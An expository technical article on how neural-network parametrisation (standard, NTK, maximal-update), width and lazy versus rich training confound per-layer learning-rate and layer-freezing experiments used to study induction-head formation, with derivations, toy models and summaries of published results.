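# How parametrisation, width and lazy training confound per-layer learning-rate experiments

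## Per-layer learning rates and what they are used to infer

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the result, and passes it on. The first layer, the embedding, turns a raw input such as a word or an image into a list of numbers. The hidden layers transform that list, and the last layer, the readout, turns it into a prediction. The network's width, n, is the number of units in a hidden layer. A unit's activation is its value for a given input, and the activations of the hidden layers are the network's internal features.

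Training starts from random weights and improves them by gradient descent. At each step the training program computes the loss L, which measures how far the predictions lie from the targets, and then the gradient, which gives for every weight the rate at which L would change if that weight changed a little. It then moves each weight θₚ a short way against its gradient:

θₚ → θₚ − ηₚ · ∂L/∂θₚ

ηₚ is the learning rate. In the textbook version of the rule, all weights share one rate η, and Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write it that way in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They also point out that an experimenter can record every weight, activation and gradient during training.

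An experimenter can also intervene, most simply by multiplying one layer's learning rate by a learning-rate factor c and leaving the other layers alone. With c = 0.1, the layer takes steps a tenth as long for the same gradient. With c = 0, it keeps its initial weights throughout training, and researchers call it frozen. A frozen layer still takes part in the computation. *Not all parameters are born equal* (2020), a study that froze parts of transformers (the architecture of most current language models), explains that the frozen part keeps applying a random transformation, which the trainable parts have to adapt to.

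### From a late circuit to a cause

Researchers usually run such experiments to find out how circuits form. A circuit is a set of weights, in one or more layers, that together carry out an identifiable computation. The most studied example is the induction head, which continues repeated patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, the head predicts B. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines an induction head as one that both looks back to the token (a word or piece of a word) that followed the earlier A and raises the probability of that token as the next one.

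In a transformer, this takes two attention heads in different layers. An attention head lets each position in a text collect information from earlier positions, and its key and query matrices determine which ones. The first head labels every token with the token before it. The second searches for a label that matches the current token and copies the token with that label.

Induction heads tend to appear abruptly in training, around the time the model gets better at using its context. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) stresses that this timing is only weak evidence of cause, so researchers intervene to test whether one causes the other.

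Suppose an experimenter trains a small transformer twice from the same random weights, and in the second run multiplies the attention layers' learning rate by 0.1. The induction head appears at step 2,000 in the first run and at step 6,000 in the second. The experimenter concludes that attention limits how soon the induction head forms, and that the other layers had learned their part of the circuit before attention did. If the slowdown had made no difference, the experimenter would have concluded that some other part of the network was the limit.

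Several published papers make similar arguments. In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) froze chosen matrices for the first 300 steps to see which had to be learned first, and concluded that the in-context mechanism probably develops late because the key-query matrices learn slowly. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) supplied working versions of parts of the circuit from the start of training, and attributed the circuit's late formation to one part that was slow to form. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) uses the argument in reverse. It trained only three parameters, found that the induction head emerged slightly sooner, and inferred that the other parameters do not help it emerge.

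The reasoning behind the slowed-attention version is that if slowing attention delays the whole network's learning, attention was the bottleneck. This is sound if the factor changes only how fast attention learns. But the gradient that reaches one layer depends on the current weights of the others, so how fast each layer learns depends on how the others have changed so far. To see how much that matters, one has to follow a weight change through to the output.

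### The tangent kernel

Take a single gradient step on one training input x′, in a network with one output f. By the chain rule each weight θₚ moves by −ηₚ · ∂f(x′)/∂θₚ · ∂L/∂f(x′). The output on some other input x then changes too, because it depends on the same weights. Adding up the contributions of all the weights gives, for a small step,

Δf(x) ≈ −K(x, x′) · ∂L/∂f(x′)

where

K(x, x′) = Σₚ ηₚ · ∂f(x)/∂θₚ · ∂f(x′)/∂θₚ

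The function K is the tangent kernel. It tells how much a gradient step on x′ changes the output on x, and so how the network, at that moment of training, generalises from one example to another. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced it as a sum with one term per parameter and no separate learning rates. Putting ηₚ inside the sum extends it to layers that learn at different rates. (The formula holds for plain gradient descent. Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the gradient of each weight, need a modified one.)

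Because K is a sum over weights, it splits by layer. For three layers with learning-rate factors c₁, c₂ and c₃,

K = η (c₁K₁ + c₂K₂ + c₃K₃)

and freezing the second layer deletes the middle term. How much this slows learning at first depends on the share of K that the layer supplied. If it supplied half, a factor of 0.1 leaves 55% of the original speed, nowhere near a tenth. If it supplied one per cent, the experimenter would hardly notice that it had stopped.

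Slowing the second layer also has a delayed effect on K₁, which measures how strongly the output responds to the first layer's weights. That response passes through the second and third layers, so K₁ depends on the second layer's weights and will develop differently once they change more slowly, even if c₁ stays the same. Whether this matters depends on how much the kernel changes during training.

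### Lazy and rich training

Jacot and colleagues proved that, with weights scaled in a particular way, the tangent kernel of a fully connected network approaches a fixed function as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, and stays fixed throughout training. Each hidden activation then changes by a vanishing amount, but together these changes are enough to change the output. Such a network behaves like a kernel method, a learning algorithm that predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between examples.

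In lazy training, the tangent kernel stays nearly constant. In rich training, also called feature learning, the kernel and the internal features change substantially. In *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024) use change in the tangent kernel as their working definition of feature learning. They acknowledge that other definitions are possible, but consider a changing kernel necessary under any of them.

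Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that the underlying cause of lazy training is scale, although the theorem seems to point to width. They compare a model with its linearised version, which keeps the output and the gradient at the initial weights and ignores all curvature. Training is lazy if the two follow nearly the same path throughout training.

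Almost any differentiable model whose output starts at zero becomes lazy when that output is multiplied by a large number α, whatever the model's size. The weights then need to move only about 1/α as far to reach the same target, so the model's gradient barely changes. The effect of width depends on the normalisation. If the output of a two-layer network is a sum over n hidden units divided by √n, the network becomes lazy as n grows, whereas dividing by n keeps it rich.

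For the squared loss Chizat and colleagues give a number to check at the start of training:

κ = (distance from initial output to target) × (size of the second derivative) / (size of the first derivative)²

Both derivatives are of the output with respect to the weights. If κ is far below 1, training will be lazy. A large κ does not rule out lazy training, because a small κ is sufficient for it but not necessary.

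Chizat and colleagues also ran the experiment on a two-layer network trained on data from a smaller, three-unit network, varying only the size of the initial weights. Training brought the loss close to zero whether those weights were small or large. The network recovered the three units when it started from small weights, but with large initial weights it fitted the data while its weights barely moved. In a 100-dimensional version of the task, errors on new data grew with the size of the initial weights.

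In *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2020) varied α over eleven orders of magnitude in deeper networks of several widths. They found that the boundary between lazy and rich training depends jointly on α and width. They advised other experimenters to establish which regime a network is in before interpreting its behaviour, because the regime will probably affect the results.

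### A network with two weights

The smallest model that can do both has one hidden unit with weight w, a readout weight a, and a single input equal to 1. Its output is

f = aw − a₀w₀

where a₀ and w₀ are the initial weights. Subtracting their product makes the output start at zero, a device that Geiger and colleagues use in their large networks. The target is 1 and the loss is ½(f − 1)².

The derivative of f with respect to a is w, and the derivative with respect to w is a. With a learning rate of 1 for both, the tangent kernel is therefore a² + w². If the steps are small, this shared rate only sets the unit of time. If the two weights start equal, they stay equal, because they follow the same equation.

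When a₀ = w₀ = 10, the product aw has to rise from 100 to 101. Each weight ends at √101, about 10.05, a change of half a per cent, and the kernel goes from 200 to 202. When a₀ = w₀ = 0.1, the product has to rise from 0.01 to 1.01. Each weight ends at about 1.005, about ten times its initial value, and the kernel goes from 0.02 to 2.02. The two networks have the same architecture, width, target and learning rate, and both fit the target perfectly, but only the first trains lazily. This is consistent with κ values of 0.005 for the large start and 50 for the small one.

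The loss curves also differ in shape. From the large start, the error shrinks exponentially from the first step. From the small start, the loss barely changes at first, because each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight and both are tiny. As the weights grow, each increases the other's gradient, and halfway to the target the output is rising about 25 times as fast as at the beginning. The loss curve is flat and then drops, much as it does when an induction head forms. Singh and colleagues explain that drop with a similar toy model that has three factors instead of two.

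Freezing a sets its learning rate to zero. That rate multiplies w² in the kernel, so the w² term disappears and only the constant a₀² is left. The table compares how long each run takes for its output to reach one half.

| | Start at 10 | Start at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel, both weights trained | 200 → 202 | 0.02 → 2.02 |
| Time to halfway, both trained | 0.0035 | 2.3 |
| Kernel, a frozen | 100, constant | 0.01, constant |
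| Time to halfway, a frozen | 0.0069 | 69 |

From the large start, freezing the weight a halves the learning speed and changes little else. From the small start, it makes learning take thirty times as long. It also removes the flat stretch and the sudden drop, because when a is fixed, the output is linear in w and the kernel cannot change. Learning is delayed because the two weights can no longer speed up each other's learning. The usual inference would identify a as the bottleneck in the small-start network, but the model is symmetrical, and freezing w instead produces exactly the same delay, so the same reasoning would also identify w as the bottleneck.

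The model is an extreme case because once a stops changing, only one trainable factor remains, and training is then lazy from any starting point. Larger networks usually keep several trainable layers that multiply one another. Bietti and colleagues remark that their transformer, even with many of its matrices frozen, is still strongly nonlinear in the rest and far from lazy. The model is also too small to show how a change of regime affects the solution, because it has only one input and its kernel is therefore a single number that can only grow or shrink. With many inputs the kernel can also change shape, which changes how the network generalises from one example to another.

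The experimenter has to answer two questions before treating a delayed circuit as evidence about the slowed layer. The first is whether changing a learning rate by the same factor is the same intervention in two networks. Freezing a, for example, was a mild intervention from one start and a drastic one from the other. Even a single layer's learning rate has no meaning on its own, as Karkada (2024) shows with a short calculation in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*. Write a layer's weights as a fixed multiplier g times a trainable matrix, and train that matrix at rate 1. The matrix's gradient is g times as large as it would be without the multiplier, and each change in the matrix is multiplied by g in the forward pass, so the layer learns exactly as if it had no multiplier and a learning rate of g². A multiplier of 3, with the matrix's initial weights reduced to a third of their size,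 is therefore equivalent to a ninefold increase in the learning rate.

The other question is whether the factor changed only the speed of learning. In the small two-weight network it also changed the regime. In the model of Bordelon and colleagues, a factor on the hidden weights alone can do this, and training becomes lazy in the limit as the factor goes to zero. In a transformer, the circuit itself may change. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) describes three possible induction circuits that compete during training. The initial size of a few weights, some of them outside the winning circuit, influences which one wins. That experiment varied initial sizes, not learning rates, but if a learning-rate factor can also affect which circuit wins, an induction head that forms late may be using a different circuit.

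## How the parametrisation sets the size of each layer's update

A learning-rate factor sets a layer's learning rate relative to the same layer's in the control run. How fast the layer learns in the control run depends on the parametrisation, the rule that sets each layer's initial weight size, forward multiplier and learning rate as functions of the width n. Two research groups using different parametrisations can train the same architecture with one learning rate for all layers and still differ by a factor of a thousand in how fast the embedding learns relative to the hidden layers. Applying a factor of 0.1 to the embedding is then a different experiment in each group, although both would describe it the same way.

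### Three exponents per layer

Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, describe a parametrisation by three exponents. Write W for the matrix that a layer applies to its input, and split it into a fixed forward multiplier and a trainable matrix w:

W = n^(−a) · w

The entries of w start with standard deviation n^(−b), and w's learning rate is proportional to n^(−c). Yang and Hu let a and b vary from layer to layer but use one c for the whole network. *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (Everett, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) also gives each layer its own c, which suits per-layer experiments better.

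The exponents leave out constant factors. A learning rate "of order 1/n" can be 0.5/n or 20/n at a given width, and the exponent specifies only that the rate halves when the width doubles.

The table below puts standard parametrisation (SP), NTK parametrisation and maximal-update parametrisation (μP) in this form. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) applies the plain update rule to a small random batch of examples at each step. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size, so a weight moves by roughly the learning rate, however small its gradient is. The last two columns, taken from Everett and colleagues, give the largest learning rates at which activations and outputs do not grow with width, assuming full alignment, which the derivation below explains.

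| Parametrisation and layer | Forward multiplier | Initial standard deviation | Largest stable rate, SGD | Largest stable rate, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP, embedding | 1 | 1 | √n | 1 |
| SP, hidden | 1 | 1/√n | 1/√n | 1/n |
| SP, readout | 1 | 1/√n | 1/n | 1/n |
| NTK, embedding | 1 | 1 | √n | 1 |
| NTK, hidden | 1/√n | 1 | √n | 1/√n |
| NTK, readout | 1/√n | 1 | 1 | 1/√n |
| μP, embedding | √n | 1/√n | 1 | 1/√n |
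| μP, hidden | 1 | 1/√n | 1 | 1/n |
| μP, readout | 1/√n | 1/√n | 1 | 1/√n |

In SP, the embedding's initial weights do not shrink with width because its number of inputs is set by the data. Only μP under SGD has the same entry for all three layers. In every other case, a single shared rate is too high for some layer or needlessly low for another.

"SP" fixes the multipliers and initial sizes, but papers pair them with different learning rates. Yang and Hu first describe SP with c = 0, a rate that does not depend on width, as in the default settings of common software. In their summary table they use c = 1, because they show that SP tolerates no rate larger than 1/n. Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, use one rate for all layers, which may depend on width in any way. Everett and colleagues use the name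 for several sets of per-layer rates. The claim "SP does not learn features" can therefore be true under one paper's definition of SP and false under another's.

### One entry, step by step

In an SP network whose activations are all about 1 in size, the gradient for a hidden-layer weight from unit j to unit i is the activation of unit j times the sensitivity of the loss to unit i. That sensitivity is about 1/√n, because it is backpropagated through the readout, whose weights are about that size. Any hidden layers in between leave the size unchanged, because their initial weights neither amplify nor shrink what passes through them. The gradient is therefore also about 1/√n, and SGD with learning rate η moves the weight by about η/√n.

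On the next forward pass, unit i adds up n of these weight changes, each multiplied by an activation. The change in the weight from unit j was proportional to unit j's activation at the time of the update. If the new input resembles the old one, the n products all have the same sign, and unit i changes by about

n × η/√n = η√n

For this not to grow with width, η has to shrink like 1/√n, which is the table's entry.

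The sum of unit i's products depends on the alignment between the weight changes and the current activations. If the two were unrelated, the products would have random signs and mostly cancel, so their sum would be about √n times one term instead of n times. Unit i would then change by about η, and the layer's largest stable rate would not shrink with width. Everett and colleagues call the two extremes full alignment and no alignment. The largest stable rate differs by a factor of √n between them in every layer that sums over n inputs. The embedding sums over a fixed number of inputs, so its rate is the same in both cases.

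The same steps give the other SP entries. An embedding weight also has a gradient of about 1/√n, but the unit's change isn't a sum over n terms, so it is only η/√n and the rate can be as large as √n. A readout weight's gradient is about 1 because the readout feeds directly into the loss. The output changes by nη, so the rate can be no larger than 1/n. Under Adam, the size of the update doesn't depend on the size of the gradient. Each hidden weight moves by η and each unit by nη, so the rate can again be no larger than 1/n.

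### Different settings, identical training

The NTK rows of the table look unlike the SP rows, yet the two can describe the same network. Multiply a layer's forward multiplier by n^(−θ) and its initial weights by n^θ, for any number θ, which means replacing a by a + θ and b by b − θ. The matrix W starts out exactly as before. How it learns depends on c. As in the calculation by Karkada, the multiplier counts twice under SGD, once in the gradient and once in the forward pass, so one step changes W by an amount proportional to

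n^(−a) · n^(−c) · n^(−a) · ∂L/∂W = n^(−(2a + c)) · ∂L/∂W

Under SGD, if c becomes c − 2θ, the sum 2a + c stays the same and the network produces the same outputs at every step of training. Adam's normalisation cancels the multiplier's effect on the gradient, so the multiplier only scales the change in w. W then changes by an amount of order n^(−(a + c)), and c must become c − θ instead. A multiplier of 3 therefore has the same effect on the update as a ninefold learning rate under SGD, but only a threefold rate under Adam.

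This translation doesn't change a learning-rate factor. If an experimenter multiplies a layer's rate by 0.1, each step changes W by a tenth as much, whatever the multiplier is. The translation does change the layer's absolute learning rate and how it compares with the rates of other layers, so two layers with equal rates before the translation will usually have unequal rates after it.

A network of width 1,024 in NTK parametrisation, trained by SGD with one learning rate η for all layers, can be rewritten in SP by removing the multiplier of 1/√1,024, or 1/32, from the hidden layers and the readout. This translation, with θ = −1/2, changes their learning rate to η/1,024. The embedding keeps the rate η because its multiplier is 1 in both parametrisations. The single rate in NTK parametrisation is therefore equivalent to using hidden and readout rates in SP that are 1/1,024 of the embedding's.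 Under Adam, they are 1/32 of the embedding's.

An experimenter who ports code from NTK parametrisation to SP and keeps one shared rate therefore speeds up the hidden layers and the readout relative to the embedding by a factor of 1,024 or 32, depending on the optimiser. Deliberately multiplying a layer's rate by 0.1 is a small change by comparison. Readers can compare a claim such as "slowing the embedding tenfold had no effect" with another paper's only if they know both the parametrisation and the optimiser.

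Under SGD, an experimenter can slow a layer by multiplying either its gradient or its learning rate by 0.1, and the effect is the same. Under Adam, multiplying the gradient by 0.1 does almost nothing, because Adam divides the factor out.

The translation for Adam is exact in theory but not in practice, because Adam adds a small constant, epsilon, to the denominator of its update to prevent division by zero. Gradients shrink as networks widen, and once a layer's gradients are smaller than epsilon, the layer learns more slowly than its nominal rate implies. Everett and colleagues found clear differences in performance between parametrisations that should have been equivalent, and the differences nearly vanished when they made epsilon smaller, scaled it per layer, or removed it. They also studied a variant of Adam that multiplies each update by the size of the layer's own weights. The translation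 for this variant does not change c, so equal learning rates stay equal.

### A near-freeze in the control run

The most common set-up is SP with one learning rate for all layers. Under SGD, the readout limits that rate to about 1/n. The embedding could use a rate of √n, which is n^(3/2) times higher, or 32,768 times at n = 1,024. At that width, ignoring constants, one step at the shared rate changes the embedding's activations by about 1/32,768 of their size and a hidden layer's by about 1/32. Under Adam, the shared limit of 1/n is right for the hidden layers and the readout but 1,024 times too low for the embedding.

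The tangent kernel shows the same pattern in the network's output. In a linear network with an embedding, one hidden-to-hidden matrix and a readout, each layer contributes its own term to the kernel. For an input vector of length 1, in SP at the start of training with one shared SGD rate, the embedding, hidden and readout terms are in the ratio 1 : n : n. At n = 1,024, the embedding supplies about one part in 2,049 of the kernel. In NTK parametrisation, with its multipliers, the ratio is 1 : 1 : 1, and the embedding supplies a third.

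Freezing the embedding reduces the NTK network's initial learning speed by a third and the SP network's by 0.05%. The SP network's embedding was already close to frozen in the control run, so its experiment compares a nearly frozen layer with a fully frozen one. An experimenter who overlooks this would probably conclude that the task does not depend on what the embedding learns.

The same reasoning applies to biases, the constants that many networks add to each unit's input. A bias acts like a weight on an input that is always 1. In a hidden layer, its gradient in SP is about 1/√n, as for an embedding weight, and no sum over n terms amplifies its effect. A shared learning rate that suits the hidden weights therefore makes the biases learn much more slowly. This conclusion follows from the arithmetic alone, and the experiments of Everett and colleagues do not test it because their models have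 no biases.

All these sizes are for one step, and the theory behind them holds the number of steps fixed as the width grows. Real training runs often have many more steps than the network has units, and over 50,000 steps, changes of one part in a thousand per step can add up to a large change. The arithmetic reliably shows that the embedding starts at a disadvantage that grows with width, but not how far the embedding will have moved by the end of a long run.

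### The initial size of the readout

The translation preserves a + b, which sets the initial size of W. This sum is 0 for the embedding and 1/2 for hidden layers in all three parametrisations. For the readout, it is 1/2 in SP and NTK parametrisation but 1 in μP, so at n = 1,024 the readout starts 32 times smaller in μP than in the other two. With suitable learning rates, SP and NTK parametrisation therefore describe the same family of networks, but neither can be translated into μP.

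Yang and Hu show why this matters with a linear network in which only the hidden matrix learns. Let vᵢ be the readout weight on hidden unit i. After one SGD step at rate η, unit i has changed by about ηn·vᵢ. The factor n comes from the aligned sum over the unit's inputs, and vᵢ is the unit's influence on the output. When the readout adds up these changes, it multiplies each one by vᵢ again:

change in output ≈ ηn · Σᵢ vᵢ²

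The squares cannot cancel. The features have moved exactly in the direction to which the readout is most sensitive.

In SP the readout weights are about 1/√n, and the sum of their squares is about 1. The output changes by ηn, while each hidden unit changes by only η√n. η has to be about 1/n to keep the change in output from growing with width, but then each hidden unit changes by 1/√n, which vanishes as the network widens. In μP the readout weights and the sum of their squares are both about 1/n. The output and hidden units both change by about η, so a constant learning rate can change the features without making the change in output grow with width. The drawback is that the output starts near zero, at about 1/√n.

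Yang and Hu analyse a version of SP whose only changes are dividing the output by √n and using a constant learning rate. The hidden matrix then learns features, but the embedding's activations still change by only about 1/n. μP makes up for this by multiplying the embedding by √n and shrinking its initial weights to match, which raises its effective SGD rate by a factor of n. μP is the only parametrisation in their stable class that updates every layer as much as stability allows and also gives the initial readout weights a lasting influence on the output.

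### Whether standard parametrisation can learn features

Yang and Hu use such calculations to prove that, in the limit of infinite width, every stable, nontrivial parametrisation either learns features or gives gradient descent with a fixed kernel, but never both. A parametrisation is stable if activations keep a constant size and the output does not grow with width, and nontrivial if training changes the output at all in the limit. It learns features if those in the last hidden layer change by an amount that does not vanish. SP and NTK parametrisation give a fixed kernel, and μP learns features. When Yang and Hu trained word embeddings in the two limits, the kernel version's vectors for American cities and states were essentially random, while the feature-learning version separated cities from states.

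They also checked the learning rates on image classifiers with two hidden layers and a squared loss. As predicted, the largest usable rate fell as 1/n in SP and stayed constant in μP. Yang and Littwin extended the dichotomy to Adam and similar optimisers in *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023), where a nonlinear counterpart replaces the fixed kernel.

The proof requires a suitable nonlinear function between the layers. Yang and Hu give an exception for linear networks with one hidden layer. If an experimenter freezes the readout so that only the first layer learns, the features change, but the network still follows a fixed kernel exactly.

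Everett and colleagues dispute the conclusion for SP and NTK parametrisation. They distinguish three kinds of alignment. The first is between a layer's weight update and its incoming activations, as in the hidden-layer derivation above. The second is between the layer's initial weights and the changes in those activations, and the third is between the weight update and those changes. Yang and Hu's result depends on the second kind being complete at the readout, meaning that the features move in the direction of the initial readout weights, as in the one-step calculation. Everett and colleagues point out that the same theory assumes no such alignment in earlier layers, and they don't assume it at the readout either.

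If every hidden activation in an SP network changes by about 1, the readout adds up n changes with weights of about 1/√n. The output then moves by about √n (32 at n = 1,024) if the changes line up with the weights, and by about 1 if they do not. When they do not line up, the SP rates in the table are safe, every layer learns at full speed, and SP learns features at infinite width, provided each layer has its own rate. With a single shared rate under SGD, either the readout is still unstable or the hidden layers barely move.

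Everett and colleagues then tested the rates by training tens of thousands of transformer language models. They used three optimisers (SGD with momentum, Adam, and the Adam variant with weight-size scaling) with the three parametrisations above and the mean-field parametrisation, which is equivalent to μP in the way that NTK parametrisation is equivalent to SP. Each model had eight transformer blocks and one of fourteen widths from 128 to 16,384, so the models ranged from 9.9 million to 26.8 billion parameters. For every combination, they searched for the best overall learning rate and compared the loss on held-out text. The table shows the Adam results for the largest models, with per-layer rates that assume full alignment between updates and activations.

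| | One shared rate | Per-layer rates | Per-layer rates with tuned constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP | 2.625 | 2.576 | 2.572 |
| NTK | 2.592 | 2.615 | 2.591 |
| μP | 2.727 | 2.646 | 2.599 |

Per-layer rates helped both SP and μP, and the best Adam model was an SP model. With tuned constants, an SP model of 15.3 billion parameters beat the μP model of 26.8 billion. Everett and colleagues note that earlier comparisons favouring μP had given per-layer rates to μP but a single shared rate to SP.

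SP and NTK parametrisation can be converted into each other, so they should perform alike with correct per-layer rates, but the NTK model is clearly worse in the second column. Everett and colleagues set their per-layer rates so that all layers have the same rate at a reference width of 1,024. By the calculation above, equal rates at that width in NTK parametrisation correspond to SP rates that differ by a factor of 32. The embedding's training speed relative to the other layers therefore differed greatly between the two models, which probably explains part of the gap, and epsilon may explain more of it.

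In the third column, each type of layer has its own constant factor, which Everett and colleagues tuned at width 1,024 and reused at every other width. For Adam, the best constants ranged from 0.15 to 11.7. Ordinary tuning can therefore produce factors nearly as extreme as the 0.1 used in a typical slowing experiment, so there is no particular reason to treat a control run with a factor of 1 for every layer as the normal case.

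The experiment does not settle the theoretical dispute, because it measures loss, and a low loss at finite width is compatible with either account of the infinite-width limit. Everett and colleagues also measured alignment during training, on a scale where 0.5 means none and 1 means complete. With Adam, the readout layer's alignment peaked above 0.9 in μP but only between 0.7 and 0.8 in SP and NTK parametrisation, and the values rose and fell over the run. They concluded that the older assumptions may be too conservative. But the two accounts disagree about how the initial readout weights align with the changing features, and the measure cannot isolate this because it takes each layer's weights and activations as a whole.

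Haas and colleagues did separate the components. They trained transformers of several widths in SP with a version of Adam and found that alignment often weakened over about 2,000 batches but hardly depended on width. The dispute is over powers of n, so the dependence on width is what matters. On this evidence, Yang and Hu's assumptions hold reasonably well.

In practice, though, networks in SP do learn features, and their best learning rates fall more slowly than 1/n, often more like 1/√n. Haas and colleagues attribute this to the loss function. With a squared loss, an output that grows with width destabilises training. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, the outputs are converted to probabilities between 0 and 1, so very large outputs only make the network very confident. Haas and colleagues prove that SP under SGD can then use shared rates up to about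 1/√n. The raw outputs grow without limit as width increases, but the activations and gradients remain stable, and at the largest of these rates the hidden layers learn features at every width. Yang and Hu's theorem does not cover this case, because their definition of stability rules out a growing output.

For experiments on circuits, which mostly use cross-entropy, this seems the most useful of the three accounts. A hidden layer in SP can learn features under a shared rate if the experimenter has tuned that rate. But at a shared SGD rate of 1/√n, the embedding's activations change by only about 1/n per step, so even a control run whose hidden layers are in the rich regime can contain a nearly frozen embedding. Two slowing experiments must also use the same loss function to be comparable.

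### One free setting

Karkada starts from three requirements for well-behaved training and uses a three-layer linear network to work out how much freedom they leave in choosing the parametrisation. First, the output must change by an amount that does not depend on width. Second, every layer's change in activations must help reduce the loss. Third, every layer's own weight update must contribute noticeably to the change in its activations, so that no layer merely passes on what earlier layers have learned. Karkada includes the third requirement to exclude "effectively frozen layers".

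The network has nine unknowns: a multiplier, an initial weight size and an activation change for each of the three layers. The requirements supply six equations, and two more come from giving the hidden activations a constant initial size. One unknown remains, which is how far the hidden activations move in a step. Karkada writes the change in each activation as n^(r − 1/2) and calls r the richness. At r = 0 the change is 1/√n and training is lazy. At r = 1/2 it is constant, and the network is in μP. (Yang and Hu use the letter r for a scale that runs the other way.)

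When the translation removes all forward multipliers, the family looks like this:

| | Embedding rate | Hidden rate | Readout rate | Initial readout weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any richness r | n^(2r) | n^(2r − 1) | 1/n | n^(−r − 1/2) |
| Lazy end, r = 0 | 1 | 1/n | 1/n | 1/√n |
| Rich end, r = 1/2 | n | 1 | 1/n | 1/n |

To make training richer, an experimenter has to shrink the initial readout and raise the embedding and hidden rates together, keeping the embedding rate n times the hidden rate. SP with one shared rate is not on this scale, because its embedding and hidden rates are equal. Karkada describes SP's readout multiplier as too large and its embedding multiplier as too small, and predicts that training will become unstable in wide networks. A convolutional image classifier in SP did diverge in Karkada's tests, but only when it was very wide and had a high learning rate. It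 trained stably at moderate widths, where Karkada suggests that ordinary SP networks may behave much like μP networks.

Scaling one layer's learning rate also takes the network outside the family. Slowing only the hidden layer tenfold makes the embedding's rate 10n times the hidden rate instead of n times, and no value of r gives that ratio. Slowing only the readout moves its rate away from 1/n, its value at every richness. The slowed network therefore has a balance between its layers that none of the well-behaved networks has, so it is not simply a lazier or richer version of the control run. A change in when a circuit forms could come from that imbalance as easily as from the slowed layer's role in the circuit.

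Karkada's requirements concern only powers of the width n, so a factor that stays at 0.1 as the network widens doesn't affect whether they are met. A factor of zero violates them at any width. But an experiment at a single width can't distinguish a constant from a power of n. At n = 1,024, a factor of 0.1 is almost exactly n^(−1/3), and only a second experiment at another width would show whether the intervention's factor is constant or shrinks with width.

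## How width changes the effect of slowing or freezing a layer

Slowing a layer by the same factor at two widths can have different effects, because the layer's speed in the control run may depend on width. In SP with one shared learning rate, the embedding trains more slowly relative to the hidden layers as the network widens.

### One factor at two widths

If two transformers in SP, of widths n = 128 and n = 2,048, are trained with Adam at a learning rate of η/n for every layer, each step changes the embedding about 16 times less in the wider one. The embedding is a lookup table with one row of n weights per token. Each embedding activation is a single weight, so a step of Adam changes it by about the learning rate, which is η/128 in the narrow network and η/2,048 in the wide one. With full alignment, a hidden unit changes by about η per step at either width, so the hidden layers learn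 equally fast in both networks. In μP, written without forward multipliers, the embedding's learning rate is the same at every width, and so is its change per step.

If the experimenter slows the embedding tenfold in the narrow SP network, the embedding's activations change by η/1,280 per step. This is still more than they change in the wide network's control run, where the embedding is not slowed.

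Haas and colleagues measured the effect in transformers trained with Adam in SP at a rate proportional to 1/n. They split the change in a layer's output into two parts:

change in output = ΔW · x + W₀ · Δx

ΔW is the change in the layer's own weights since the start of training, x is its current input, W₀ is its initial weights, and Δx is the change in its input, which comes from earlier layers. After 2, 10, 100 and 700 batches, the embedding's own contribution, ΔW · x, was proportional to 1/n, where n is the width, as the arithmetic predicts. The contributions of the hidden layers and the readout did not depend on width.

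Layer normalisation behaved like the embedding. It rescales a layer's activations to a standard size and then multiplies each by a trainable gain, so it involves no sum over n weight changes. The activations leaving the last normalisation layer changed by the same amount at every width, but only because changes from earlier layers passed through it. The contribution of its own gains shrank as width increased. An experimenter who judges whether a layer is learning by watching its activations can therefore mistake changes from earlier trainable layers for changes in the layer itself.

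Adam's epsilon can slow a wide network's embedding further, even in μP, where each embedding weight's gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/width. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) therefore recommends shrinking that layer's epsilon at the same rate. For example, if epsilon is fixed at 10⁻⁸ and the typical gradient at width 128 is 10⁻⁷, Adam's step is 91% of its nominal length. At width 2,048 the gradient is 16 times smaller, and the step falls to 38%.

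### Sixteen combinations of SP and μP

In *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) tested whether the embedding's speed matters for what the network learns, which the arithmetic doesn't show. They were investigating why a learning rate tuned on a small model suits a large one better in μP than in SP. They trained GPT-style transformers on FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of educational web text, using AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks every weight slightly at each step (weight decay). Each model had twelve blocks and one of eight widths from 128 to 2,048, and trained for 10,000 steps of about a million tokens each. The learning rate rose during the first 20% of training (the warm-up), stayed constant for the next 60%, and fell during the rest.

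SP and μP differ in four settings for such models. Attention scores determine how much each position uses information from the others, and d is the size of one attention head.

| Setting | SP | μP |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding learning rate | 1/n | constant |
| Layer-normalisation learning rate | 1/n | constant |
| Initial variance of readout weights | 1/n | 1/n² |
| Divisor of attention scores | √d | d |

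Choosing each setting separately gives 16 combinations. Kalra and Barkeshli trained all of them at every width, with 20 learning rates and eight strengths of weight decay. They described the final loss near the best learning rate by a parabola:

L(ν; n) ≈ L*(n) + ½ H(n) · (ν − ν*(n))²

ν is the base-2 logarithm of the learning rate, L*(n) is the lowest loss at width n, ν*(n) is the value of ν that reaches it, and H(n) is how steeply the loss rises on either side. They assumed that L*, ν* and H each follow a power law in n. They then compared the combinations by how well the formula fitted, how low a loss it predicted at infinite width, and whether a slightly wrong learning rate raised the loss more or less as the network widened.

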